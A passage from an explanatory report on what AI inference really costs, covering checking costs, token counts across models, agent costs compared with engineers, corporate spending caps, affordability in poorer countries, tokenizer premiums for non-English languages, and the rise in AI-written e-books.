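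cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

The next table applies this to the two models from the first example, with a checker who earns $15 an hour and always spots a wrong answer.

| Checking time per attempt | $0.01 an attempt, 20% success | $0.04 an attempt, 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | $0.044 |
| 30 seconds | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| 2 minutes | $2.55 | $0.60 |
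| 10 minutes | $12.55 | $2.82 |

With two minutes of checking per answer, tokens are 2% of the cost for the cheap model and 7% for the better one. Checking increases the better model's saving per finished task from half a cent to almost two dollars, because the checker reads about one answer for each success instead of five. The better model would cost less per finished task at any price up to about $1.80 an attempt, 45 times its actual price.

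Checking can also make majority voting worthwhile, since a person has to check only the winning answer. Suppose a model costs one cent an attempt and is right 60% of the time, and taking the most common of five answers raises that to 75%. The token cost per correct answer rises from 1.7 cents to 6.7 cents, but the full cost, including two minutes of checking each time, falls from 85 cents to 73.

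A customer who skips the check pays for the mistakes. If each wrong answer costs $10 to fix later, the average task costs $8.01 with the cheap model and $1.04 with the better one. Saving three cents on tokens makes little sense in that case, but more sense for sorting a shop's emails, where an employee might lose a few seconds to a mistake.

### The same token price and a different bill

Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember have the same token prices for short prompts, yet the cost of an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests ranged from 4 to 25 cents in November 2026. Willison reproduces the results, which include these scores on the firm's Intelligence Index:

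| Model and effort setting | Approximate score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 19 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 9.5 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | 23.5 | $0.10 |
| Muse Ember, extra high | 34 | $0.12 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extra high | 34.5 | $0.25 |

Haiku was the cheapest of the three at low effort and the most expensive at high effort. With reasoning off, Luna cost more than Haiku at low effort and scored half as much. At the top of the range, Ember scored slightly higher than Haiku for little more than half the cost. Haiku's surcharge on prompts over 100,000 tokens may account for some of the difference in cost.

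These costs are averages over all tasks, including those the model got wrong. The index combines several kinds of score and isn't a simple success rate, so dividing the cost by the score wouldn't give a cost-of-pass.

Costs differ even more among larger models. In October, running Artificial Analysis's whole test suite cost $1,336 with Qwen3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1. The next table shows four models for which Willison also gives scores, with their token prices at the time.

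| Model | Input / output price per million | Score | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | 53 | $2,407 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $5,324 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 58 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | $13,129 |

Argon, Astra and Fable had the same score, but Fable cost more than five times as much to run as Argon. Astra and Fable had the same basic token prices, so their bills differed mostly because they processed different amounts of text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7,260 to run, a third more than Astra, even though its price per token was a fifth of Astra's.

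Artificial Analysis ran most of the models at maximum effort, and a customer who chose a lower setting would pay less. Google has since doubled Argon's prices, which would raise its bill to about $4,800.

A price cut for a new version can mislead customers in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. At high effort, the cost of Willison's pelican drawing fell by more than 20%, from 18.37 cents to 11.55. At maximum effort it rose from 63.21 cents to 88.71, which means the newer model used about 75% more tokens. One drawing at each setting doesn't tell us much about the two models in general, but it shows that a task can cost more on a model with a lower list price.

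### Whether the average task has become cheaper

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the market. The method multiplies each model's list price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then applies a hedonic regression like the one for token prices. The main results, converted to percentages, are:

| Version of the index | Period | Change per year | 95% interval |
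|---|---|---|---|
| All months in one regression | Apr 2025–Jul 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | Sep 2025–Jul 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | Mar–Jul 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The three versions differ on whether the price rose or fell, and every interval includes zero. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per task, and has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

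The main problem is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026 and Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations are from before July 2026. If a provider had updated a model in the spring so that it needed half as many tokens, the saving would not have shown up in the index.

These data also can't refute Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance is falling 13-fold a year. That estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, and Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest for some score between April 2025 and July 2026. If each month a model spent on that list is counted separately, the data cover 54 of 578 entries, or 9%. The cheapest way of doing the average task could have become far cheaper while the task's price stayed flat, without Zhu's data showing it.

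### Does harder work stay expensive?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that progress on hard tasks comes with a lasting cost. His argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. Developers can improve a reasoning model by giving it more of this training or by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it.

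In October 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used charts that OpenAI had published with o1 to compare the effects of more computation for reasoning and more for RL training. Using 100 times as much for reasoning raised the model's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training.

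A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for reasoning with every answer. Ord writes that these recurring costs "can't be made up in volume". In one of Ord's examples, RL added about 1% to the cost of training and let the model make good use of reasoning 30 times as long. If the 1,600 reasoning tokens behind an answer in the earlier bill grew by that factor to 48,000, their cost on GPT-6.2 Astra would rise from 6.4 cents to $1.92.

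More RL training was worthwhile while RL was a tiny part of the total. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on the rest of training, increasing RL tenfold again makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an academic version of his argument, concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

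In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful and that harder tasks often need more steps, but disagrees about how long the cost lasts. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and also train models to reason more briefly.

Denain's main example is the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about five million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Denain's rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost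 $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Denain also doubts the comparison between training and reasoning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the rates from a few points. Better training methods could also improve the return on RL. In one study Denain cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in computation, although the experiments were much smaller than the training of o1.

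Much of this dispute is about which cost matters. Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of the newest abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models is rising, which fits Ord's account. Denain is talking about the cost of the same ability a year or two later. Even if Denain is right, a company that always wants the best model can face a higher bill every year, because it moves on to a new and expensive ability before the old one gets cheap.

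Later evidence supports Denain on how quickly the cost of a given result falls. Seven months after the reply, Epoch AI's larger study found that the cost fell 13-fold a year on average, and 75-fold for a score that a model had only just reached. A company willing to pay $5,000 for that $50,000 job would have to wait 17 months if the cost fell fivefold a year, 12 months at tenfold and about six at 75-fold. Denain warns that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the wait for real work could be longer.

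### Agents and engineers

In his other argument, Ord compares agents with the people who might do the same work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an hourly rate for the agent.

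The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

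Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising, and notes that it covers few models. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive.

METR's task-by-task data suggest much lower costs than Ord's figures, which imply $240 for a two-hour task. The median cost of GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks was $1.29. Models that completed tasks near their 50% horizon did so for roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, and that share hasn't risen as horizons have grown.

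Part of the difference comes from how Ord calculated the hourly rate. The METR chart shows how a model's horizon grows as the spending limit for each task rises. A higher limit may allow a model to finish some four-hour tasks, which could raise its overall horizon to 1.6 hours. If such a task costs $20, the model is working at $5 an hour. Dividing the $20 by the 1.6-hour horizon instead gives $12.50 an hour. The lower estimate is therefore a more convincing measure of what an agent's successful work costs.

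However, the 3% figure covers only successful attempts and excludes checking. For example, an engineer would do a two-hour task for $240, and an attempt by the model costs $7.20. If half of the attempts fail at the same cost, each success costs $14.40 in tokens. The next table adds the cost of an engineer checking each attempt at $120 an hour, assuming that retries are independent.

| Checking time per attempt | Cost per success | Share of the human cost |
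|---|---|---|
| None | $14.40 | 6% |
| 5 minutes | $34.40 | 14% |
| 20 minutes | $94.40 | 39% |
| 1 hour | $254.40 | 106% |

If checking takes more than about 56 minutes, having the engineer do the whole task is cheaper. Automatic tests make agents much more attractive for programming than these figures indicate, but an engineer may still need to read code that passes them.

### Why the total bill rises

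A company's spending on AI can rise even when every task gets cheaper, because it may have models do more tasks and longer ones. On the day Willison used Claude Fable 5 as an agent, mostly for programming, the model processed nearly 59 million tokens, about 2,400 times as many as the roughly 25,000 used for the two questions about a report in the earlier bill.

Agents also work without waiting for someone to type a question. Uber reports that automated agents now start a growing share of its AI sessions, for jobs such as reviewing code, repairing failed tests and investigating bugs. The company breaks its spending down like this:

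total spending = number of users × each user's sessions × instructions in a session × model requests for each instruction × tokens in a request × token price

An agent may send the model many requests to carry out one instruction. If the price per token halves and each of the other five terms grows by a quarter, total spending still rises by about half.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the amount of agent work the industry's chips can handle grew 4.6-fold in a year. It also estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

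### Uber's spending cap

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each AI coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of AI tools. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, finds the overspending unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

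Uber had also encouraged the spending. The American Bazaar reports that the company told staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by how much they used it. Employees can now see their spending on a dashboard and need permission to exceed the cap.

The $1,500 cap is generous for ordinary reading and writing. It would pay for GPT-6 Luna to read the 90,000-word book 125,000 times. But it would pay for only 18 days like Willison's with Fable 5, just under a working month.

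It is also small next to an engineer's pay. Willison calculates that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year in tokens, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for its US software engineers. If pay is a fair measure of what an engineer's work is worth, the tools would have to make that engineer about 11% more productive to cover their cost. Most employees presumably spend less than the limit, so their tools would need to produce a smaller gain.

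*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also capped employees' use of AI, and that Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used. Apple lowered its existing cap in November, according to Tilo (2026) in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*.

Uber has since slowed the growth of its bill without reducing use. Between February and August, the number of employees using agents each week grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Total spending has been roughly stable since April, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). But Uber's own chart shows that spending rose overall between February and August, so the cost per request fell by less than a factor of 9.4.

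Uber tracked the costs of a single model to separate its own savings from the effect of switching models. The cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%. Uber also sends simple tasks to cheaper models, and its chief technology officer says trying open-weight models has helped lower the bills.

Some of the other savings came from how the software handles long sessions. Uber limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. If each request adds 10,000 tokens and the model rereads everything before it, a session that grows to a million tokens takes 100 requests and processes 50.5 million tokens of input. Splitting the same requests into two sessions of 40 and one of 20 reduces that to 18.5 million, although the agent then can't use the text from earlier sessions.

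Uber also extended its cache storage from five minutes to an hour, because engineers often pause for longer than five minutes. If an engineer sends ten requests in an hour, each more than five minutes after the last, the five-minute cache expires between requests. At Anthropic's rates, storing the shared text again for each request costs 12.5 times the price of sending it once uncached. The one-hour cache reduces this to 2.9 times.

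## Who can afford to use AI for reading and writing

Uber lets an engineer spend $1,500 a month on a single AI coding tool. Most people who want help with reading or writing have far less to spend, but they also need far fewer tokens. Whether they can use AI depends on its cost as a share of their income, and on whether they have a phone, an internet connection and a way to pay.

### Ten articles a day and a million books

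Suppose someone has GPT-6 Luna summarize ten articles a day. Each article is 3,000 tokens long, or about 2,250 words, and each summary is 500 tokens. Over 30 days the bill is:

| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 900,000 | $0.10 | $0.090 |
| Summaries | 150,000 | $0.50 | $0.075 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.165** |

That is about 17 cents a month. If Luna generated four reasoning tokens for every token of summary, the total would be 47 cents. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the summaries would cost $13.20 a month, or $37.20 with reasoning.

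A nurse could afford to use Luna to keep up with several medical journals, and a shopkeeper who reads slowly could use it to get the main points of the day's news. But few such people buy tokens directly. They need an app that fetches the articles and sends them to the model, and the app's developer will charge more than 17 cents a month.

Having Luna read a million books of 120,000 tokens each would cost $12,000. A 500-word summary of every book would add $333, and OpenAI's batch service would halve the total. A large library that has already scanned its collection could therefore get a searchable description of each book for less than one librarian's annual salary. With Astra, the reading alone would cost $960,000.

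The library would need to choose its questions carefully, because sending all the books again would cost another $12,000. Checking the results could cost far more. If a librarian spent one minute checking each description, the work would take 16,667 hours and cost $250,000 at $15 an hour. Checking a sample of 1,000 descriptions for five minutes each would cost $1,250.

A small publisher that receives 2,000 manuscripts a year could have Luna read them all for $24, or Astra for $1,920. A person who spent six hours on each would need 12,000 hours, so the editors presumably read only the opening pages of most submissions now. Luna could sort the manuscripts by subject and flag the ones that fit the publisher's list. Letting it reject manuscripts would be riskier, since a small model in the *SagaScale* tests answered only half of the questions about a novel correctly.

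### Twenty dollars in three countries

Many chatbot subscriptions cost about $20 a month. The next table compares that with average monthly income in a rich, a middle-income and a low-income country. The incomes are rounded 2024 figures for national income per person, divided by 12.

| | United States | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income per person | $7,000 | $225 | $50 |
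| $20 subscription | 0.3% | 9% | 40% |
| Ten summaries a day with Astra | 0.2% | 6% | 26% |
| Ten summaries a day with Luna | 0.002% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

Luna's 17 cents is about the same share of income in Malawi as a $20 subscription is in the United States. The subscription would have to cost 64 cents in India to be the same share of income there.

These averages count children and include company profits, so they aren't wages. Because incomes are unequal, most people in all three countries live on less than the average, so the subscription is even less affordable for a typical Malawian than the table suggests.

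Exchange rates can raise the price further. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists the dollar at about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026. At those rates, a $20 subscription rose from 18,000 naira to 27,200 while its dollar price stayed the same. Token prices have fallen fast enough to outweigh this. OpenAI's smallest model costs a tenth as much per token as it did in June, so even if the naira lost half its value, Nigerians would pay a fifth of the old price.

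### Free services, phones and payment cards

Someone who can't spare $20 can use a free chatbot. OpenAI offers its mid-range model, Terra, to free users of two of its products and to subscribers on Go, its cheaper plan. Ten summaries a day would easily fit within most free limits, but a student asking twenty questions about a whole book might run out of messages or find the book too long to upload.

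Cheap inference matters even to people who use AI for free. At list prices, ten summaries a day cost $1.65 a month with GPT-6.1 Terra. For 100 million people, that would be about $2 billion a year, compared with $200 million for Luna. The provider's own cost is lower than the list price, but the gap between the models shows why a free service usually includes a cheaper model or a tight limit. When inference gets cheaper, the provider can loosen the limit or offer a better model for the same money.

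A month of the articles and summaries uses about four megabytes of mobile data, which would cost less than half a cent at $1 a gigabyte. Installing the chatbot's app may use far more data. A $60 smartphone that lasts three years costs $1.67 a month, ten times as much as the Luna tokens, and the buyer usually has to pay the full $60 at once, which is more than a month's average income in Malawi.

Buying tokens usually requires a bank card that works for foreign purchases, which many people in poor countries don't have. There may also be a minimum payment. If the smallest deposit is $5, someone who needs 17 cents' worth of tokens a month has to pay for two and a half years in advance. Local companies can remove some of these obstacles. Sarvam, an Indian developer, charges for its models in rupees.

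Some people can't get these services at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic leave China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries. Residents can still use Chinese chatbots or run an open-weight model on their own computers, if they have one powerful enough.

### Why some languages need more tokens

An Indian who reads in Hindi pays more for the same article than one who reads in English, because the tokenizer splits the Hindi text into more tokens. To build a tokenizer, a developer usually starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary is full, typically at 100,000 to 260,000 entries. If most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in rarer languages stay split into several. In the worst case, each byte becomes a separate token, so a single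 letter in many Indian scripts takes three tokens.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested this explanation by training tokenizers on equal amounts of text with different shares of French. The French version of a document needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the English one when the training text contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Raising the share from a quarter to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%, because the two languages compete for space in the vocabulary.

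The price also depends on the language. In Serval's sample of news articles, the French translations were 18% longer in characters than the English originals. OpenAI's tokenizer also used 15% more tokens per character for French, and together these made the French versions 36% more expensive.

Researchers first measured these gaps in 2023, when Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed that this led to higher API bills across 22 languages. Newer tokenizers have closed much of the gap for some languages but none of it for others. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. The table gives the number of tokens in each language per English token, using the same tokenizer.

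| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o cut the extra cost of Hindi from 378% to 57%, but the extra cost of Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, rose slightly. Sarvam's tokenizer handles all six languages fairly well, so the high token counts for Odia and Santali come from OpenAI's choices rather than from the languages themselves.

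A language written in the Latin alphabet can still need more tokens than English. Mizo, for example, needs 1.8 times as many with OpenAI's newer tokenizer. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English words. Writing a Hindi text this way cut its token count by 60% with GPT-4's tokenizer, but it makes little difference with the newer one.

Results also vary with the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, a somewhat lower ratio than Arimbur and colleagues found. Even at that ratio, a prompt limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens of English.

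Somide reports much higher ratios for some African languages on OpenAI's tokenizer, including 7.36 for Amharic and 2.26 for Zulu. But these figures compare tokens per word, and one word in such languages can mean as much as several English words. For example, "I love you" in Zulu is *ngiyakuthanda*. If a tokenizer used three tokens for the English and six for the Zulu, the Zulu would cost twice as much, but the per-word ratio would be six. Somide's figures therefore probably overstate the extra cost of Zulu and Amharic, though Amharic must still be expensive.

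### What the extra tokens cost

Arimbur and colleagues priced a customer support service that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. The next table shows the monthly costs they calculated, in rupees, for GPT-4o and Sarvam 105B. It also includes the cost for GPT-6 Luna at current prices, based on the assumption that Luna has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

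| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Luna | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56,600 | 2,600 | 3,600 |
| Hindi | 89,100 | 4,200 | 4,700 |
| Odia | 283,600 | 13,200 | 5,100 |

The service costs less than a quarter as much in Odia with Luna as it does in English with GPT-4o. Falling prices have therefore saved Odia speakers more than a perfect tokenizer would have. They still pay five times as much as English speakers for the same model, and Sarvam is much cheaper for them than Luna, although Luna is cheaper in English. These prices don't measure how good the answers are.

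The difference is larger for long texts. An Odia translation of the 90,000-word book would take about 600,000 tokens, which is over Luna's threshold for long prompts. Reading it in one request would cost 12 cents, ten times as much as the English version, for only five times as many tokens. Serval describes a similar effect in long conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the French version reaches the higher price on the 29th turn and the English version on the 41st. Between those turns, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one.

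Comparing prices between companies is even harder, because their tokenizers also differ on English. Serval's English articles took about 52,000 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 84,000 with the one in recent Claude models. The French translations took about 71,000 and 122,000. If Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still use these tokenizers, then at the same price per token, Fable would cost about 60% more than Astra for an English document and 70% more for a French one. Both differences are larger than the 30% used earlier for the book, which was Anthropic's figure for the change from its own previous tokenizer.

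A developer can't easily replace the tokenizer of a finished model, because the model has learned to work with its particular tokens. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) instead added tokens for characters that the existing tokenizer split into several pieces. They tested this on a small Llama model in 12 languages. The new tokens encoded the same text in a shorter sequence, and the model's internal state at the end of the text was often similar with either encoding. This suggests that the model could still process the text in much the same way.

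### Translating and simplifying

A translation may be more useful than a summary to someone who doesn't read English well. It also costs more, because the output is as long as the article. At Luna's prices, translating the same ten articles a day would cost about 80 cents a month for Hindi and $2.34 for Odia. Rewriting them in simpler English at the same length would cost 54 cents. A phone's built-in software could read the result aloud to a blind reader.

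These are all small sums even in India, where $2.34 is 1% of the average monthly income. Quality is a greater concern. Serval cites a study by Lundin and colleagues that found models were less accurate in African languages that needed more tokens per word, so speakers of those languages may pay more and get worse answers.

Models have improved greatly in larger languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares scores in English and Japanese on MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. GPT-4o scored 89% and 80% in 2024. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages differed by no more than two points. A model that can answer exam questions in Japanese can probably also translate and simplify Japanese text well, but the test doesn't measure either skill, or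 whether a reader understands the result.

### The case that cheap inference widens access

The hope that falling prices will bring AI to people with little money depends on several claims:

1. The price of a given level of performance keeps falling.
2. Models at that level are good enough for the reading and writing that people with little money want done.
3. Price is what keeps many of those people from using the models now.
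4. So, as prices fall, more of them will use AI to read and write.

There is strong evidence that prices are falling, though the measured rates differ widely. New users benefit from the fastest rate because they have no existing software and can choose the cheapest model that meets their needs.

Whether cheap models are good enough depends on the job and the language. A small model can summarize a news article in English or Hindi. It is less likely to give a reliable answer about a whole novel, or about a contract in Santali. Readers who rely on a translation because they can't read the original are also the least able to spot its mistakes.

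Cheaper tokens make no direct difference to people who already use free chatbots, or to people who can't use one because they have no electricity or phone. Lower prices help most when an organization is paying, such as a clinic that wants to answer patients' questions by text message. Somide priced a service in Africa that answers a million queries a month, with 1,000 words each way. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would cost $182,700 a year in English and about $1.35 million in Amharic. At Luna's prices, with the same token counts, it would cost about $8,800 in English and $64,600 in Amharic. A charity that could never raise $1.35 million a year for the Amharic service might be able to raise $64,600.

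People often reply that only cheap models get cheaper while the best ones remain unaffordable, and there is good evidence for this. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing, Astra launched on September 3 at twice the price of OpenAI's previous flagship. Even after November's price cut, Astra costs 80 times as much per token as Luna. On chatbot plans that it bills by the token, OpenAI also charges five times as much for GPT-6 Pro as for the standard GPT-6.

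The reply doesn't refute the claim that access has widened. A farmer who gets a usable translation from Luna is better off than with none, even if a bank has Astra. The difference between the models matters more where people compete. If a landlord's lawyer uses Astra to draft a claim and the tenant uses Luna to answer it, the tenant may have been better off when neither side had a model.

But the tenant could also pay to use Astra once. In the earlier bill, the two questions about a 7,500-word report cost 27 cents with Astra, which is 0.1% of an average month's income in India and 0.5% in Malawi. People on low incomes can't afford the best models for everyday use, but many could afford them for an occasional important document if they had a way to make such a small payment.

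### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives those for the second quarter of 2026. The Global North is roughly the world's rich industrial countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
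|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and the gap in percentage points has grown. The ratio between the two groups' rates of AI use has hardly changed, though, because both rates rose by about a quarter. So far, cheaper inference has not closed the gap or made it much worse.

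Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Counting only people who are online, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, and the ratio between the two falls from 1.79 to 1.30. This adjustment is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages. Education probably explains some of the remaining gap. By Microsoft's figures, 70% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48% in the South.

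Income matters most to AI use among poorer countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap in use grows sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000, and that fewer than 10% of people use AI in some of the poorest countries. Income explains little of the variation among rich countries. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of use in the first quarter, at 70%, while the United States was 21st at 31%, behind Spain and Hungary.

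Language also seems to affect who uses AI. Microsoft found that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most speak languages with little text online, used AI less even after allowing for income and internet access. But the share of people using AI in Laos has since grown by 31% in less than a year, one of the fastest rates in the world.

These are estimates from data that Microsoft collects from its own software, adjusted for the devices people use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that some countries have too little data and are given a regional average, and that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft reports rapid growth in Russia and Iran, so those two results are especially uncertain. The measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, and it counts someone who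 asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day.

Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in local languages. In South Korea, use jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Use in Japan also grew quickly as models improved in Japanese, though new national policies took effect at about the same time. Neither example isolates the effect of better models, but both suggest that price was not the main obstacle, because free chatbots were free both before and after the models improved.

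The figures also end in June 2026, before OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July. The cut didn't change the model, so comparing apps that used Luna with apps that used other models would be a good test of the effect of price alone. The price comparisons from OpenRouter mostly show developers moving between hosts of the same model. They don't show how many people started using AI because it became cheaper.

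### Three times as many e-books

Cheap text has increased the number of books published. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, about 120,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and about 300,000 a month in late 2025. The figures come from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), which uses data collected on a random sample of more than 330,000 titles.

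Researchers ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through a program that detects AI-generated text. It found almost none in books published before 2023. The share of new books containing AI text rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. These shares are about what they would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, which suggests that the detector works well.

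The increase was largest in practical nonfiction. Monthly releases of travel books peaked in 2025 at nine times their 2022 peak, and self-help releases at five times theirs. Other publishing records show no such boom. The number of ISBNs, the codes that identify books for the trade, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Most of the new titles are evidently self-published e-books without ISBNs.

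Few people read books with AI text. In the sample, these books averaged 5.9 reader ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others, partly because the AI books are newer. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that an AI book gets 61% fewer ratings. Readers also scored the AI books slightly lower, at 4.22 stars out of 5 compared with 4.46.

A larger number of worse books can still include more good ones. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 older books whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They compare these with a million newer books whose average is half a point lower. The number of books above each level of quality would be:

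| Quality above | 200,000 older books | 1,000,000 newer books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,700 | 66,800 |
| 2 | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| 3 | 270 | 233 |

There are twice as many fairly good books but slightly fewer excellent ones. The real data look similar. In categories where releases grew fastest, the top 200 books each month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were more popular than earlier books at the same ranks.

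Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases by less than 1% in 2023, about 3% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. In their simplest model, that value is proportional to:

log (1 + sum of e^quality over all books)

Every additional book makes the sum larger, so in this model a bad book can never leave readers worse off. But readers have to search through bad books to find a good one, so the 7% is probably too high, unless Amazon's rankings hide the bad books so well that nobody wastes time on them.

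Cheap models have clearly allowed new people to publish. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had sold poorly, were the most likely to use AI. This accounts for most of the difference in popularity between books written with AI and those written without it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Authors who were publishing before 2023 have released more books since then, but the study doesn't measure their earnings.

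The falling price of tokens probably explains little of the boom. Generating 90,000 words cost 24 cents with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and costs six cents with Luna now, and hardly anyone would decide to write a book to save 18 cents. Even 24 cents was small compared with $7.93, the average price of an AI book in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample. Longer answers, better prose, and free or fixed-price chatbots are more likely causes. In a survey of 1,229 authors in April 2025, 45% used AI in their work, and 85% of those used ChatGPT. More than three quarters of the authors who didn't use AI considered it unethical, an objection that lower prices don't address.
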